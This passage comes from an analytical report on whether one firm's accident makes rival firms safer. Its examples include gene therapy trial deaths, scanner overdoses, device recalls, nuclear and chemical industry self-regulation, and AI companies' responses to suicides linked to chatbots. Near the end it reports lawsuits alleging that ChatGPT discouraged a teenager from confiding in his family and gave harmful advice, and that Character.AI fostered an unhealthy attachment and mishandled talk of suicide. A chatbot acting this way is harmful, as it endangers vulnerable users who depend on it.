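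The FDA's new requirements did not bind developers in China, which moved faster with adenovirus, the older vector. Its regulator approved a cancer treatment that used adenovirus in 2003, four years after Gelsinger's death, though Western regulators would probably have found the evidence too thin.

### How Kite passed Juno

Juno Therapeutics is the usual example of a company that fell behind its rivals because patients died. In 2016 it was developing CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's T cells (a kind of immune cell), add a gene that makes them attack cancer cells, and return them to the blood. Novartis and Kite Pharma were developing very similar treatments, and all three targeted CD19, a protein on the surface of cells in certain blood cancers.

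In July 2016 the FDA put a hold on ROCKET, Juno's trial of a therapy called JCAR015 in adults with leukaemia, after three patients died of brain swelling. Juno blamed fludarabine, a chemotherapy drug it had recently added to patients' preparation for treatment. The FDA lifted the hold within days, once Juno agreed to stop using the drug.

That explanation was wrong or incomplete. In November two more patients, who had not received fludarabine, died of brain swelling, and Juno itself stopped the trial. Its shares fell 24% that day, according to BioCentury's *Juno hammered on new ROCKET deaths* (2016). Juno ended the programme on 1 March 2017, mainly because of the treatment's toxicity, according to AJMC's *Juno's ROCKET Trial, Evaluating CAR-T Treatment in Leukemia Patients, Shelved* (2017).

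Investors did not at first expect rivals to benefit. After the first hold on Juno's trial, Kite's shares fell about 9% in after-hours trading, Bluebird's 3.5% and Celgene's 1.4%, while Novartis's did not move, according to Fortune (2016). When Juno halted the trial again in November, Kite fell by almost 4%, according to BioSpace's *Juno Halts CAR-T Trial for Second Time Following Additional Patient Deaths*. These figures are not adjusted for movements in the wider market. Celgene was Juno's partner and shareholder, so it lost money on Juno directly, and CAR-T was too small a part of Novartis's business to move its share price much. Kite's fall is the best evidence of contagion because its business was almost entirely CAR-T.

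The contagion did not last. The FDA approved Novartis's therapy in August 2017 and Kite's in October. Gilead had agreed in August, before Kite's approval, to buy the company for $11.9 billion, and investors who had sold their Kite shares after Juno's accidents missed the gain. Juno recovered too, and in January 2018 Celgene agreed to pay $87 a share for it, almost four times its price on the day of the November 2016 halt.

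Kite was at least as far along as Juno before anyone died in ROCKET. Kite aimed to apply for approval at the end of 2016, and Juno by early 2017. Kite published promising interim results in September 2016, two months before Juno's second halt. Scrip's *Three Deaths In Trial Mean Clinical Hold For Juno's Lead CAR-T Therapy* links to later coverage that called Novartis and Kite "neck-and-neck", with Juno third. The deaths removed a close competitor, but there is little sign that they sped up Kite's approval.

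Kite's first approval was also for a different cancer, lymphoma, and Novartis's was for leukaemia patients up to the age of 25. Adults over 25 with leukaemia, whom Juno had hoped to treat, had to wait until the FDA approved a Kite therapy for them in October 2021. The rivals' first approvals therefore did little for these patients.

In May 2017, while the FDA was reviewing its application, Kite disclosed that a lymphoma patient in its own trial had also died of brain swelling. Its shares fell sharply, but the FDA did not stop the programme. Kite had treated more than a hundred patients and could show that such deaths were rare, whereas five of the few dozen patients in ROCKET had died. The FDA did require boxed warnings about dangerous immune reactions and nerve damage on both Kite's and Novartis's products.

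Juno's second CAR-T therapy, JCAR017, did not make up the lost time. Juno had started that programme before ending JCAR015 (Keown, 2017, *Juno Finally Drops Problem CAR-T Drug That Caused Deaths*), and the results were encouraging. But regulators did not approve JCAR017 until February 2021, more than three years after Kite's therapy. The deaths explain only part of that gap, because the Covid-19 pandemic also delayed factory inspections.

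### Sarepta and its Duchenne rivals

Sarepta Therapeutics was the market leader when patients died in 2025. Its gene therapy Elevidys, already on sale, treats Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that destroys boys' muscles. Elevidys uses an AAV called AAVrh74 to deliver a shortened gene for dystrophin, the muscle protein the boys lack.

In March and June 2025, Sarepta announced that two boys who could no longer walk had died of acute liver failure after treatment. A third death became public in July. According to Clinical Trials Arena, a 51-year-old man with a different muscle disease had died in a Sarepta trial of a product that carried another gene in the same AAVrh74 vector.

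Investors reacted to the second death as if one rival would gain. On 16 June Sarepta's shares fell 42%, and those of Solid Biosciences rose more than 11%, according to MarketBeat. Solid was testing its own shortened dystrophin gene in a different AAV. But Solid was much smaller than Sarepta, so its shareholders gained only tens of millions of dollars, while Sarepta's lost about $1.5 billion.

The FDA's actions in July all concerned Sarepta. According to AABB's *Sarepta Pauses Gene Therapy Shipments Following Patient Deaths* (2025), the agency asked the company to stop shipping Elevidys, put holds on its limb-girdle muscular dystrophy trials and withdrew a "platform technology" designation. The designation, granted a month earlier, would have let Sarepta reuse evidence about AAVrh74, a vector shared by several of its programmes, when applying to sell other products. The shared vector was now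 a reason to stop those programmes at once.

In July, BioCentury's *Another Jesse Gelsinger moment for gene therapy?* (2025) asked whether the whole field faced another crisis, but rivals kept far more freedom than the comparison with Gelsinger suggests. Solid and a larger rival, Regenxbio, could continue their Duchenne trials. After ten days, the FDA also let Sarepta resume shipments of Elevidys for boys who could walk. In November, it restricted the drug to those patients and added a boxed warning about liver failure.

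However, they had a less predictable regulator. Some biotechnology companies' shares jumped when Vinay Prasad, the FDA official responsible for gene therapies, left at the end of July 2025. BioWorld reported only a mild reaction to his return two weeks later. BioPharma Dive's *Gene Therapy* lists another rally on news of his exit in 2026. Investors plainly thought that one official could slow several companies. But Prasad had been sceptical of Elevidys for years before the deaths, so not all of this can be counted as regulatory spillover from them.

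Fidler (2026), in *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO*, reports that by July 2026 Sarepta had lost most of its market value in two years, and Elevidys's sales were falling as competitors approached the market. The competitors also had problems unrelated to Sarepta's accidents. Wu (2026), in *FDA again turns back Capricor Duchenne cell therapy*, reports that in November the FDA refused for a second time to approve a Duchenne cell therapy from Capricor, which it accused of "serious data integrity violations".

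Gene therapy rivals may also face a higher standard of proof. The FDA first approved Elevidys in 2023 because it made patients' muscles produce the shortened protein, before Sarepta had shown that this improved their lives. In an opinion column, *FDA Should Demand Proof, Not Just Protein, for Duchenne*, Lee (2026) argues against relying on the protein in future approvals. A stricter rule would lengthen trials for Regenxbio and Solid. The main argument for such a rule is that Elevidys missed its goal in a later trial, which would have been a problem even if nobody had died.

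### Intellia's gene-editing trials

Intellia Therapeutics had its accident late in development. Its treatment, nex-z, uses the gene-editing tool CRISPR to switch off a gene in the liver that makes a harmful protein, which builds up in the heart or nerves. Tiny balls of fat called lipid nanoparticles, rather than a virus, deliver the editing tool. Intellia had given nex-z to about 450 people by October 2025, when one of them developed severe liver damage.

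Intellia paused its two large trials, MAGNITUDE and MAGNITUDE-2, and two days later the FDA put both on hold. Intellia's shares fell by about half in early trading on 27 October, and shares of a rival, CRISPR Therapeutics, fell 10%, according to *Intellia stock tumbles after pausing gene therapy trials on safety concerns* (2025). The American stock market rose by about 1% that day, so CRISPR Therapeutics' abnormal return was probably a little worse than −10%. The patient died in early November, and Intellia's shares fell again, by almost 29%, according to pharmaphorum's *Intellia shares fall after hospitalised CRISPR patient dies*.

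CRISPR Therapeutics had more in common with Intellia than Solid had with Sarepta. It used the same editing tool and was also developing treatments that lipid nanoparticles carry to the liver, so its investors had good reason to fear contagion. They had little reason to expect it to win Intellia's future patients, because the two companies were mostly pursuing different diseases.

Other rivals already sold non-gene-editing treatments for the disease nex-z was meant to treat. Fierce Biotech's *Patient dies after receiving Intellia's CRISPR therapy* named Alnylam, BridgeBio and Pfizer, and quoted analysts who thought the liver damage could "severely limit the commercial potential" of nex-z. These companies, whose treatments did not share the suspected fault, could keep customers they might otherwise have lost to nex-z. They would benefit mostly in the future, because Intellia was not yet selling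 anything.

The hold lasted about three months for the smaller trial and four for the larger. Intellia's shares rose 22% in early trading when the FDA lifted the first hold in January 2026, according to *Intellia's nex-z moves ahead, but only for ATTR-PN for now* (Carey, 2026). In March, the company announced that it would monitor patients' livers more closely, give steroids for early signs of liver damage and exclude people with certain liver problems or very weak hearts (Intellia, 2026).

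Another Intellia treatment that edits a liver gene then succeeded in its final trial. It prevents attacks of hereditary angioedema, a disorder that causes dangerous swelling, and Intellia released further positive results in June (Maddox, 2026, *Intellia touts 'paradigm-shifting' phase 3 data for one-time HAE treatment*). Since even Intellia could bring a similar product this far within months of the accident, the accident is unlikely to have done lasting harm to gene editing at other companies.

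### When do firms drop projects after a competitor fails?

In *Trials and Terminations*, Krieger (2021) measured how often a failure leads competitors to give up, using 10,639 drug projects that entered phase II trials between 1997 and 2014. Each project was one drug for one disease. Phase II is usually the first real test of whether a drug works, and it is expensive enough that bad news gives a company good reason to reconsider.

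Krieger compared projects that had a competitor fail in the past two quarters with projects of the same age and disease area that had not. The model estimates how news of a competitor's failure changes the rate at which firms drop projects. Its coefficients convert to percentages the same way as those in the Medicaid study of painkillers.

| What the failed project had in common | Coefficient | Change in the rate of dropping a project |
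|---|---|---|
| The disease, but not the technology | −0.048 | −5% (not significant) |
| The technology, but not the disease | 0.158 | +17% |
| Both | 0.739 | +109% |

Krieger found that firms were less likely to quit after a competitor's failure only where few companies were working on the disease. That is the response we would expect if the main effect of a failure were to leave more customers for everyone else. In other cases, the technical lesson outweighed the commercial opportunity, especially when the failed project closely resembled the firm's own.

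Most firms still continued their projects. The average project had a 1.2% chance of ending in any quarter, or about 2.4% over two. A 109% increase after a very close competitor's failure brings the two-quarter figure to about 5%, so roughly 95 in 100 projects would continue. Krieger estimated that if firms hadn't learned from competitors' failures, they would have ended 129 fewer projects than the 2,550 they dropped. This learning freed more than $2 billion for other uses.

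Two projects with the same flaw might also fail independently at about the same time, which would look as if one had learned from the other. So Krieger repeated the analysis with only young projects, which were unlikely to have results of their own, and found a similar effect. Some companies also said why they had changed their minds. After Incyte's cancer drug failed in 2018, Bristol-Myers pulled out of three trials, and NewLink Genetics stopped a melanoma trial of a similar drug, citing its competitor's failure.

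Firms whose drugs had reached phase III, the last and largest trial stage, did not respond to phase II failures. By then they had evidence of their own and gave less weight to a competitor's. This fits Kite's behaviour in 2016, when it had its own patients' results to rely on. An accident is therefore more likely to stop a rival that has just started trials than one about to finish them.

Having many competitors with the same technology seems to make firms take more risks. Projects with more than five such competitors were 24% more likely to end at any point in phase II, which Krieger takes as a sign that firms start riskier projects when others will soon test the same idea. But firms rarely wait for those results. Patents expire and trials are costly, which creates what Krieger calls a "racing environment".

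The study offers limited evidence about deaths, because most of the failures were drugs that did not work well enough and only some involved serious harm. Krieger also excluded failures during FDA review, to avoid mixing technical lessons with signals about how strict the regulator was, so the results provide little evidence about clinical holds.

### Which part of the treatment caused the death?

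Krieger counted two drugs as sharing a technology if they acted on the same molecule in the body in the same way. In gene therapy, the danger may instead come from the vector, and the same vector can carry different genes for different diseases. Two companies could therefore look unrelated in Krieger's data but face the same risk of liver failure.

A safety problem can also affect rivals that use different vectors. In trials by Pfizer, Sarepta and the French organisation Genethon, five boys with Duchenne developed severe muscle inflammation after gene therapy. The three therapies used different AAV vectors, but all delivered a shortened dystrophin gene. The sponsors compared their data and found that the boys were missing similar parts of their own dystrophin gene, so their immune systems probably attacked the new protein as foreign. Changing the vector would not have protected them. Developers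 instead excluded boys with those mutations, which made the trials safer but left fewer boys eligible.

In September 2025 a girl under four with a rare brain disorder died about 65 hours after receiving a gene therapy made by Capsida, an American company. She was the first patient in the trial. 虎嗅网's *又一例女童基因治疗致死案被披露* (2026), a Chinese account of a medical report published in December 2025, describes damage to the lining of her blood vessels. Capsida had modified the virus's outer shell, or capsid, to help it enter the brain. Because a second trial, for Parkinson's disease, used the same capsid, Capsida had to close it before treating anyone.

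The report also gave other companies with brain-targeting vectors a reason to look for damage in the first few days after dosing. Monkeys in Capsida's original safety study had received about twice the girl's dose and seemed healthy months later. When researchers repeated the experiment with a higher dose, different preventive drugs and brain examinations after three days, they found swelling, and one monkey died.

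A fault common to many AAVs would affect far more companies. In November 2026 Novartis confirmed nine reports of tumours in patients given Zolgensma, its AAV treatment for a muscle-wasting disease (McKenzie, 2026, *Novartis confirms 9 reported cases of tumors in patients treated with Zolgensma*). Thousands of children have had Zolgensma, and some would have developed tumours anyway. If the vector caused any of the reported tumours by inserting itself into DNA, Sarepta, Solid and Regenxbio would all have to worry about the same risk, even though they use different AAVs.

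Rival developers can respond to a death only if they learn of it. In March 2025 a six-year-old girl died days after a gene-editing treatment in a trial at a Shanghai hospital. Her death became public only in July 2026, through an investigation by the journal Science and the website Retraction Watch (The Straits Times, *Patient death in China gene editing trial draws fire*, 2026). For those 16 months, other developers could not use the case to check whether their own treatments might cause the same immune reaction.

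## Does a rival's accident make firms spend more on safety?

A developer that hears of a death at another company has to decide whether to make its own product safer, but it makes part of that decision before any accident happens. A firm has more to fear from a disaster of its own if its customers would switch to a competitor than if its competitors would lose business too.

### What a safety measure is worth to a firm

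Suppose a firm can pay $5 million for a measure that cuts its chance of a fatal accident by 10 percentage points. Suppose also that the switching effect dominates, so an accident costs the firm $100 million and its rivals gain $60 million. The measure saves the firm an average of 10% × $100 million = $10 million, so the firm buys it. But an accident costs the industry only $40 million, because most of the lost business goes to rivals. A single owner of all the firms would therefore save an average of only $4 million from the measure and wouldn't buy it.

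If the contagion effect dominates, an accident might cost the firm $40 million and its rivals $60 million. The measure is then worth only $4 million to the firm, so the firm doesn't adopt it, even though it would save the industry $10 million.

| Main effect | Accident firm | Rivals | Measure's value to the firm | Measure's value to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching | −$100 million | +$60 million | $10 million | $4 million |
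| Contagion | −$40 million | −$60 million | $4 million | $10 million |

Switching rewards a firm for its own care. Contagion weakens that reward but gives firms a reason to police each other. Under contagion, the safety measure is worth $6 million to the rivals, so they would come out ahead by paying the missing $1 million or forcing the careless firm to act. Under switching, they expect to earn $6 million from that firm's carelessness, so they have good reason to keep their own safety techniques secret.

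However, policing takes organisation. If twelve rivals would share the $60 million loss equally, the measure is worth $500,000 to each, so none would pay its $1 million cost alone.

Neither sum includes the harm to the people who are hurt. If an accident causes $200 million of harm that no firm has to pay for, the measure prevents another $20 million of harm on average. Society would gain from it even at a price of $15 million, which neither the firm nor the industry would pay. Courts can make firms pay for some of this harm by awarding damages, but a firm can't pay more than it owns. A start-up worth $30 million has at most $30 million to lose, so the measure is worth no more than $3 million to its owners.

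A rival's accident can make a safety measure more or less valuable to a firm. If the firm finds the same flaw in its own product, it may realise that the measure would cut its risk by 20 points rather than 10, which doubles the measure's value. But if the accident has already frightened away half the firm's business, the measure is worth less because the firm has only half as much left to protect.

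### When customers judge the whole group

Contagion depends on collective reputation, the reputation that firms share because outsiders cannot tell careful firms from careless ones. *A Theory of Collective Reputations* (Tirole, 1996) gave the first formal account of how such reputations form and last. Its examples are corrupt officials and workers who make shoddy goods, but the reasoning also applies to firms that skimp on safety.

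In the model, a supplier meets a new customer each period. Some suppliers are always honest, some always cheat, and the rest are opportunists who cheat when it is profitable. Customers offer more valuable work to a supplier they trust. They know how common each type is, but only sometimes find out that a particular supplier has cheated before.

Tirole's 1993 working paper derives the condition for opportunists to behave well. In its simplest form, where the chance of exposure does not depend on how often the supplier has cheated, the condition is:

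G < δ × x × (B − b)

G is what the supplier gains by cheating once, and x is the chance that a later customer knows about the cheating. B is what the supplier earns from a trusting customer, and b is what it earns from a wary one. The discount factor δ is the weight the supplier gives to the next period, and it is lower if the supplier may soon leave the market.

With δ = 0.9, x = 0.5, B = 10 and b = 4, the right-hand side is 2.7, so an opportunist won't cheat for a gain of less than that. If customers hear of past cheating only one time in ten, the limit drops to 0.54. If customers distrust everybody, a supplier with a clean record earns 4 like all the others, so it has nothing to lose by cheating and does so. The same group of suppliers can therefore end up behaving well or badly, and either way customers' expectations prove correct.

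One bad episode can permanently push a group of suppliers from the good state into the bad one. If the temptation is so large for a single period that every opportunist cheats, those suppliers have tainted records and carry on cheating. Newcomers have done nothing wrong, but customers can't tell them from existing suppliers and treat them warily too. If the suspicion would take long enough to fade, newcomers do better by cheating from the start, so the number of tainted suppliers never falls. A short crackdown doesn't help, because one period of good behaviour doesn't restore trust.

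An accident differs from cheating because a careful firm can be unlucky. Even so, the model shows how contagion could make an industry less safe after an accident, since a firm that customers will distrust anyway gains little from being careful. By the same reasoning, making each firm's own record easier to see could help.

Where customers can't see individual records, the group has to discipline its members. In Tirole's example of a car manufacturer, buyers know the brand but not the worker who fitted the brakes. Workers take care because the company may catch and fire them, and they have more to lose if its reputation lets it pay them well. An industry could discipline its members in the same way if expulsion would hurt them.

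### How scanner makers responded to radiation overdoses

Researchers can rarely observe what firms spend on safety, so they count patents, new products or later accidents instead. The clearest evidence that rivals do more comes from a serious but nonfatal accident with medical scanners. In October 2009 the FDA warned that Cedars-Sinai, a hospital in Los Angeles, had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT scans of the brain. The hospital had changed the settings on a GE scanner. Investigators eventually found about 385 overexposed patients at six hospitals, some of whom had been scanned on Toshiba machines.

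Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Risk-Mitigating Technologies*, compared patents for controlling or shielding radiation with other patents for the same kinds of equipment, from 2005 to 2015. After the overdoses, safety patents rose by about 110% relative to the others. Some of that increase could have come from engineers moving over from other scanner projects, so Galasso and Luo also compared safety patents with patents for unrelated equipment, such as artificial joints. Most of the estimated increases from this comparison were between 56% and 87%, and the strictest estimate was 36%. Applications to sell new radiation-based scanners rose by about 30% relative to other medical devices, and the increase came from products whose summaries mentioned the radiation dose.

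GE and Toshiba responded, and so did Siemens and Philips, whose scanners were not involved. Together, the five largest makers increased their safety patents by 280%. GE's shares fell on the news but its main competitors' shares did not, so the competitors' extra safety work was not a response to a loss of market value.

Galasso and Luo attribute the increase to hospitals' willingness to pay for lower doses. Older Americans' use of high-radiation scans fell by about 20% relative to other scans, but hospitals became about 25% more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine.

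The makers could also draw on a method, known to engineers since the 1970s, that builds a clear image from much less radiation by starting with a guess and repeatedly correcting it. Engineers had shelved it because it took about 45 minutes to produce one slice of an image, against 30 seconds for the usual method. Faster computers had since made it practical, and it could cut doses by up to 90%. GE and Siemens introduced it in 2010, Toshiba and Philips in 2011, and Hitachi, the smallest of the five, in 2015. Firms in an industry without such an unused method could probably have done less.

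The makers' trade association also acted, publishing a standard in October 2010 for warnings that appear when a scan is about to exceed a set dose. It later added others in response to FDA recommendations. The makers probably found it easier to agree because the hospitals had made the errors and the FDA had found no violation by the makers. No company had to admit that its machine was dangerous or spend months on a recall.

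### When lawsuits reach the suppliers

Galasso and Luo found in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019) that fear had the opposite effect on medical implants. Vitek, the leading American maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. Its patients could recover little from it, so many sued DuPont, the large chemical company that had supplied the plastic. Makers of silicone faced similar lawsuits over breast implants.

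Many of these suppliers stopped selling to implant makers of any kind, because implants were a tiny part of their business and had become a large part of their legal risk. Galasso and Luo counted patents for heart valves, replacement joints and all other implants except jaw and breast implants. Between 1990 and 1995 these patents fell by 36% relative to patents for other medical devices. American firms cut back more than foreign ones, which could more easily buy plastics abroad, so a general loss of demand for implants can't be the whole explanation.

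In 1998 Congress protected material suppliers from most such lawsuits, and implant patents gradually recovered four to five years later. The economists put the cost of the missing devices at no less than $4.1 billion a year, without subtracting the benefit of any injuries avoided. They counted all inventions, not only safer ones, but a lack of plastic also prevents a maker from building a safer heart valve.

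Liability doesn't usually reduce innovation. Galasso and Luo cite a study by Viscusi and Moore of large American manufacturers in the 1980s, which found that firms with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. Implants were different because the lawsuits targeted suppliers that had little to gain from staying in the market. But Galasso and Luo's *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, which follows leading device makers, found that lawsuits also affected rivals. After lawsuits over one type of device, both the companies sued and others selling that type introduced fewer new products, although they did not patent less.

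### Device makers speed up after competitors' recalls

Rivals may also respond to an accident by launching products sooner. In 2005, after several patients died, the company Guidant recalled some of its best-selling implanted defibrillators, which shock a failing heart back into rhythm. Guidant did not submit another new defibrillator to the FDA for six years, while its main competitors, Medtronic and St. Jude Medical, submitted new models in quick succession. Guidant also changed owners in 2006, which probably lengthened the gap.

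Ball, Macher and Stern (2019), in *Recalls, Innovation, and Competitor Response*, found the same pattern across the American device industry. They matched recalls from 2003 to 2015, excluding those for trivial faults, with the dates when companies asked the FDA to approve new products. On average, companies submitted minor new devices about 160 days apart. A company's next submission came 75 days later than expected when its own recalls in the previous two years rose by one standard deviation, and 42 days earlier when its competitors' recalls did.

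The response came almost entirely from companies with many kinds of product, and it was strongest where there were few competitors. Those are the companies and markets with the most to gain from switching. For major new devices, which usually need clinical trials, competitors' recalls had no clear effect overall. The study covered only 191 such devices, so it could easily have missed an effect.

These figures measure the development schedule, not safety effort. A company that submits a device 42 days early may have moved staff onto the project, or it may have tested less. *Product Recalls and New Product Development*, from the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition, appears to be a later version of the study. Its abstract reports a smaller acceleration of just over two weeks, and only at public companies and those with broad product ranges. The researchers found no evidence that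 the time a company took after a recall predicted the quality of its later products. So it isn't obvious that faster development made devices more dangerous, or that the delays at companies with recalls made theirs safer.

The scanner and recall studies can both be right. Scanner makers could win customers by offering a lower dose, whereas competitors of a recalled device only needed to have a product on sale. It also matters whether the accident takes a product off the market. The overdoses didn't, so they left no gap for competitors to fill.

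Drug companies respond differently. Galasso and Luo cite work by Krieger and colleagues which found that after a company withdrew a drug, its competitors did less research, while the company itself did more, mostly by buying other companies' projects. This fits the earlier finding that a close competitor's failure leads drug developers to abandon projects.

### Do firms learn from other firms' accidents?

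A firm that learns from its rivals' accidents can become safer without spending more. Airlines should be good at this, because investigators publish the causes of crashes. Haunschild and Sullivan (2002), in *Learning from Complexity*, tested this using accidents and less serious incidents at American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They counted an airline as having learned if its accident rate later fell, after allowing for other influences.

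Airlines with varied operations improved with other airlines' experience. More specialised airlines learned mainly from their own accidents, and learned more when those accidents had several different causes.

One airline executive told the researchers why variety helps. The executive's airline had two accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without removing ice from the plane, and in the other, mechanics forgot to put covers back on the engines, which then lost their oil. The accidents seemed unrelated until the airline noticed that everyone involved had been hurrying because the airline put so much emphasis on leaving on time. A competitor reading about only one of the accidents would have learned to check for ice or engine covers, but might have missed the more important lesson about hurrying.

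A firm may know about a danger and still not act on it. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that British Airways, the only other airline flying Concordes, had recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995, but Air France had not made them.

Space launch is another industry where failures are public. Madsen and Desai (2010), in *Failing to Learn?*, found that organisations became more likely to launch successfully as their failures accumulated. Lessons from failure also lasted longer than lessons from success, according to the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010).

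Firms may learn much less than these studies suggest. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* lists both among studies that use similar statistical models, which predict the next result from running totals of past successes and failures. In the paper's tests on random data with a constant 1% chance of failure, the usual model regularly showed strong learning from failure where there was none.

Part of the error is arithmetic. Any record can be divided into stretches that each begin just after one failure and end with the next. Successes accumulate within each stretch, so the failure always comes when their count is highest. As a result, the model's estimates show past successes making failure more likely and, to compensate, past failures making it less likely.

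The researchers then applied a better method to liver transplants, testing whether a patient's death changed the results of the next few operations. They found no direct evidence of learning, and in some versions of the analysis one failure made another slightly more likely. Surgeons may differ from airlines, and this part of the study covered only people's own failures, not those of others. Still, a falling accident rate is weak evidence that firms learned from a rival's accident, especially in aviation, where better aircraft and stricter rules were making every airline safer anyway.

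Evidence on product recalls has a similar gap. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis conclude in *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research, that firms tend to have fewer recalls in the period after they have had one. They leave to future studies the question of whether a firm's suppliers and business customers learn from its recalls.

### Nuclear operators as "hostages of each other"

Firms in the example's contagion case had a reason to police each other, and the American nuclear industry did so after the accident at Three Mile Island. In March 1979 a reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted. Nobody died, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stopped issuing new operating licences for about a year, and public opposition to nuclear power grew.

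Other operators could not profit from the accident because electricity companies at that time served fixed territories. A frightened customer in Pennsylvania couldn't switch to a company in Ohio. But another meltdown anywhere might have closed every operator's plants. The political scientist Joseph Rees named his 1994 history of the period, *Hostages of Each Other*, after this shared danger.

In December 1979 the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every company with a nuclear plant joined. INPO sends a team to each plant about every two years, including experienced staff borrowed from other companies. The team watches people at work, and INPO then scores the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The scores aren't public, but the companies' chief executives meet each year and hear how their plants compare.

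Embarrassment didn't always make plant owners improve safety. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did little. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down because operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the company's directors a scathing assessment of its management, and within months the president had resigned and the chairman had announced his early retirement.

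INPO's criticism of Peach Bottom mattered because the NRC could close the plant, though INPO could not, and because a long shutdown costs a company hundreds of millions of dollars. The operators' own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, also requires INPO membership and considers INPO's scores when setting premiums, so the owner of a poorly run plant pays more every year even without an accident.

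Federal law also makes operators share the cost of one another's accidents. Since 1975, if the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own insurance, every reactor owner in the country has been liable for a share of the excess. The maximum is now more than $150 million per reactor. The industry therefore bears some of the cost of harm to outsiders, and each operator has a financial reason to care how the others run their plants.

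Emergency shutdowns, a common measure of how smoothly plants run, fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. The NRC imposed many new requirements in the same years, so the drop can't be credited to INPO alone. INPO's reviews also missed some serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

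### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical producers responded with a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care, and in 1988 the main American trade association made it a condition of membership. Members promised to follow codes on accident prevention, pollution, transport and emergency planning. They assessed their own progress, and by 2000 the association had not expelled any of them for failing to comply.

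King and Lenox published the best-known test, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, that year. Using government records of toxic releases from 1987 to 1996, they found that members were reducing their pollution more slowly than other chemical companies. Companies with poor records may have joined to hide among better ones. In 2013 Gamper-Rabindran and Finger tried to allow for such differences between members and non-members, and estimated that the programme raised members' toxic air pollution by about 16%.

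The same two economists found a much better result for accidents in a companion study of almost 3,000 plants between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that Responsible Care prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. The size of that estimate depends heavily on their statistical method, because members and non-members differed in many ways.

If both results are right, members worked on preventing accidents, which threatened them, and neglected routine pollution, which mostly hurt other people. An explosion at one chemical plant makes the news and frightens the neighbours of other plants, but one company's routine pollution seldom harms other companies.

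A programme can also protect an industry's reputation without making it cleaner. Barnett and King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others' share prices after Responsible Care began. Investors may have believed that members were safer, or expected the programme to prevent new laws. Either way, members had less reason to police each other because another company's accident hurt them less.

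In the 2000s the association began to require audits by outside firms. But Responsible Care never had INPO's backing. No regulator could close a company's plants across the country at short notice, insurers did not tie premiums to the programme's results as they did to INPO's, and the members made thousands of different products, so one inspector could hardly compare them all. Voluntary commitments by AI companies have the same weakness unless somebody can enforce them. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes giving a government agency the power to require every relevant AI provider to adopt the necessary fixes after one company's accident.

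## What have other AI developers done after one of them failed badly?

Nobody has shown that a general-purpose AI system caused a disaster on the scale of Bhopal. But AI companies have had to respond to suicides that families blame on chatbots, an air strike on a school in which AI may have played a part, and a break-in by one company's own software. These cases are too few for the statistical methods researchers use to study plane crashes, so most of the evidence is dates, announcements and the reasons companies gave.

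### Deaths linked to chatbots

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October, alleging that the app had drawn Sewell into an intense emotional attachment and had not responded properly when he talked about suicide. She also sued Google, which had hired Character.AI's founders that August and licensed the company's technology. A federal judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle her case and several others, so no court decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

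The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his family and gave him harmful advice. OpenAI denies that it caused his death, and says ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help and that he got around its safeguards. The company has acknowledged that those safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November, four of them over suicides.

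The Raines also blame competition with Google. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o, the model Adam used, one day before Google presented new AI products in May 2024. If they are right, competition had reduced OpenAI's safety testing well before anyone was hurt.

Proving that a chatbot caused a particular death is difficult because so many people in distress use one. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, which is 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. Some of them would have died whatever ChatGPT wrote. But with so many vulnerable users, a small flaw in how a chatbot responds could harm many people before anyone noticed a pattern.

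### How other chatbot makers responded

After the Uber and Cruise accidents, regulators mostly dealt with the firm responsible, but with chatbots they turned to the whole industry. On 11 September 2025, 16 days after the Raines sued, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. They included Character.AI and OpenAI, but also Snap and Elon Musk's xAI, which no family had sued over such a death. The FTC had reason to question all seven companies because their chatbots do much the same thing. The FDA similarly put the same warning on every JAK inhibitor.

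State laws followed, taking effect in New York in November 2025 and in California in January 2026. Both require companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind users that they are talking to a machine. Garcia campaigned for the California law, which also lets people sue if a violation harms them. This regulatory spillover is modest, because a large developer can meet these requirements without delaying its next model.

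The firms being sued made the biggest changes. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, and in November Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its characters.

Some firms that faced no lawsuit over a suicide also made changes. In August 2025 Meta said it would train its chatbots not to discuss suicide, self-harm or eating disorders with teenagers. Meta was probably responding more to its own scandal, because Reuters had just revealed internal guidelines that allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. In December Anthropic, which doesn't allow users under 18, described a new system that detects signs of suicidal thoughts and shows the user where to get help. Anthropic may have been preparing for California's law, which was about to take effect, as well as learning from OpenAI's case.

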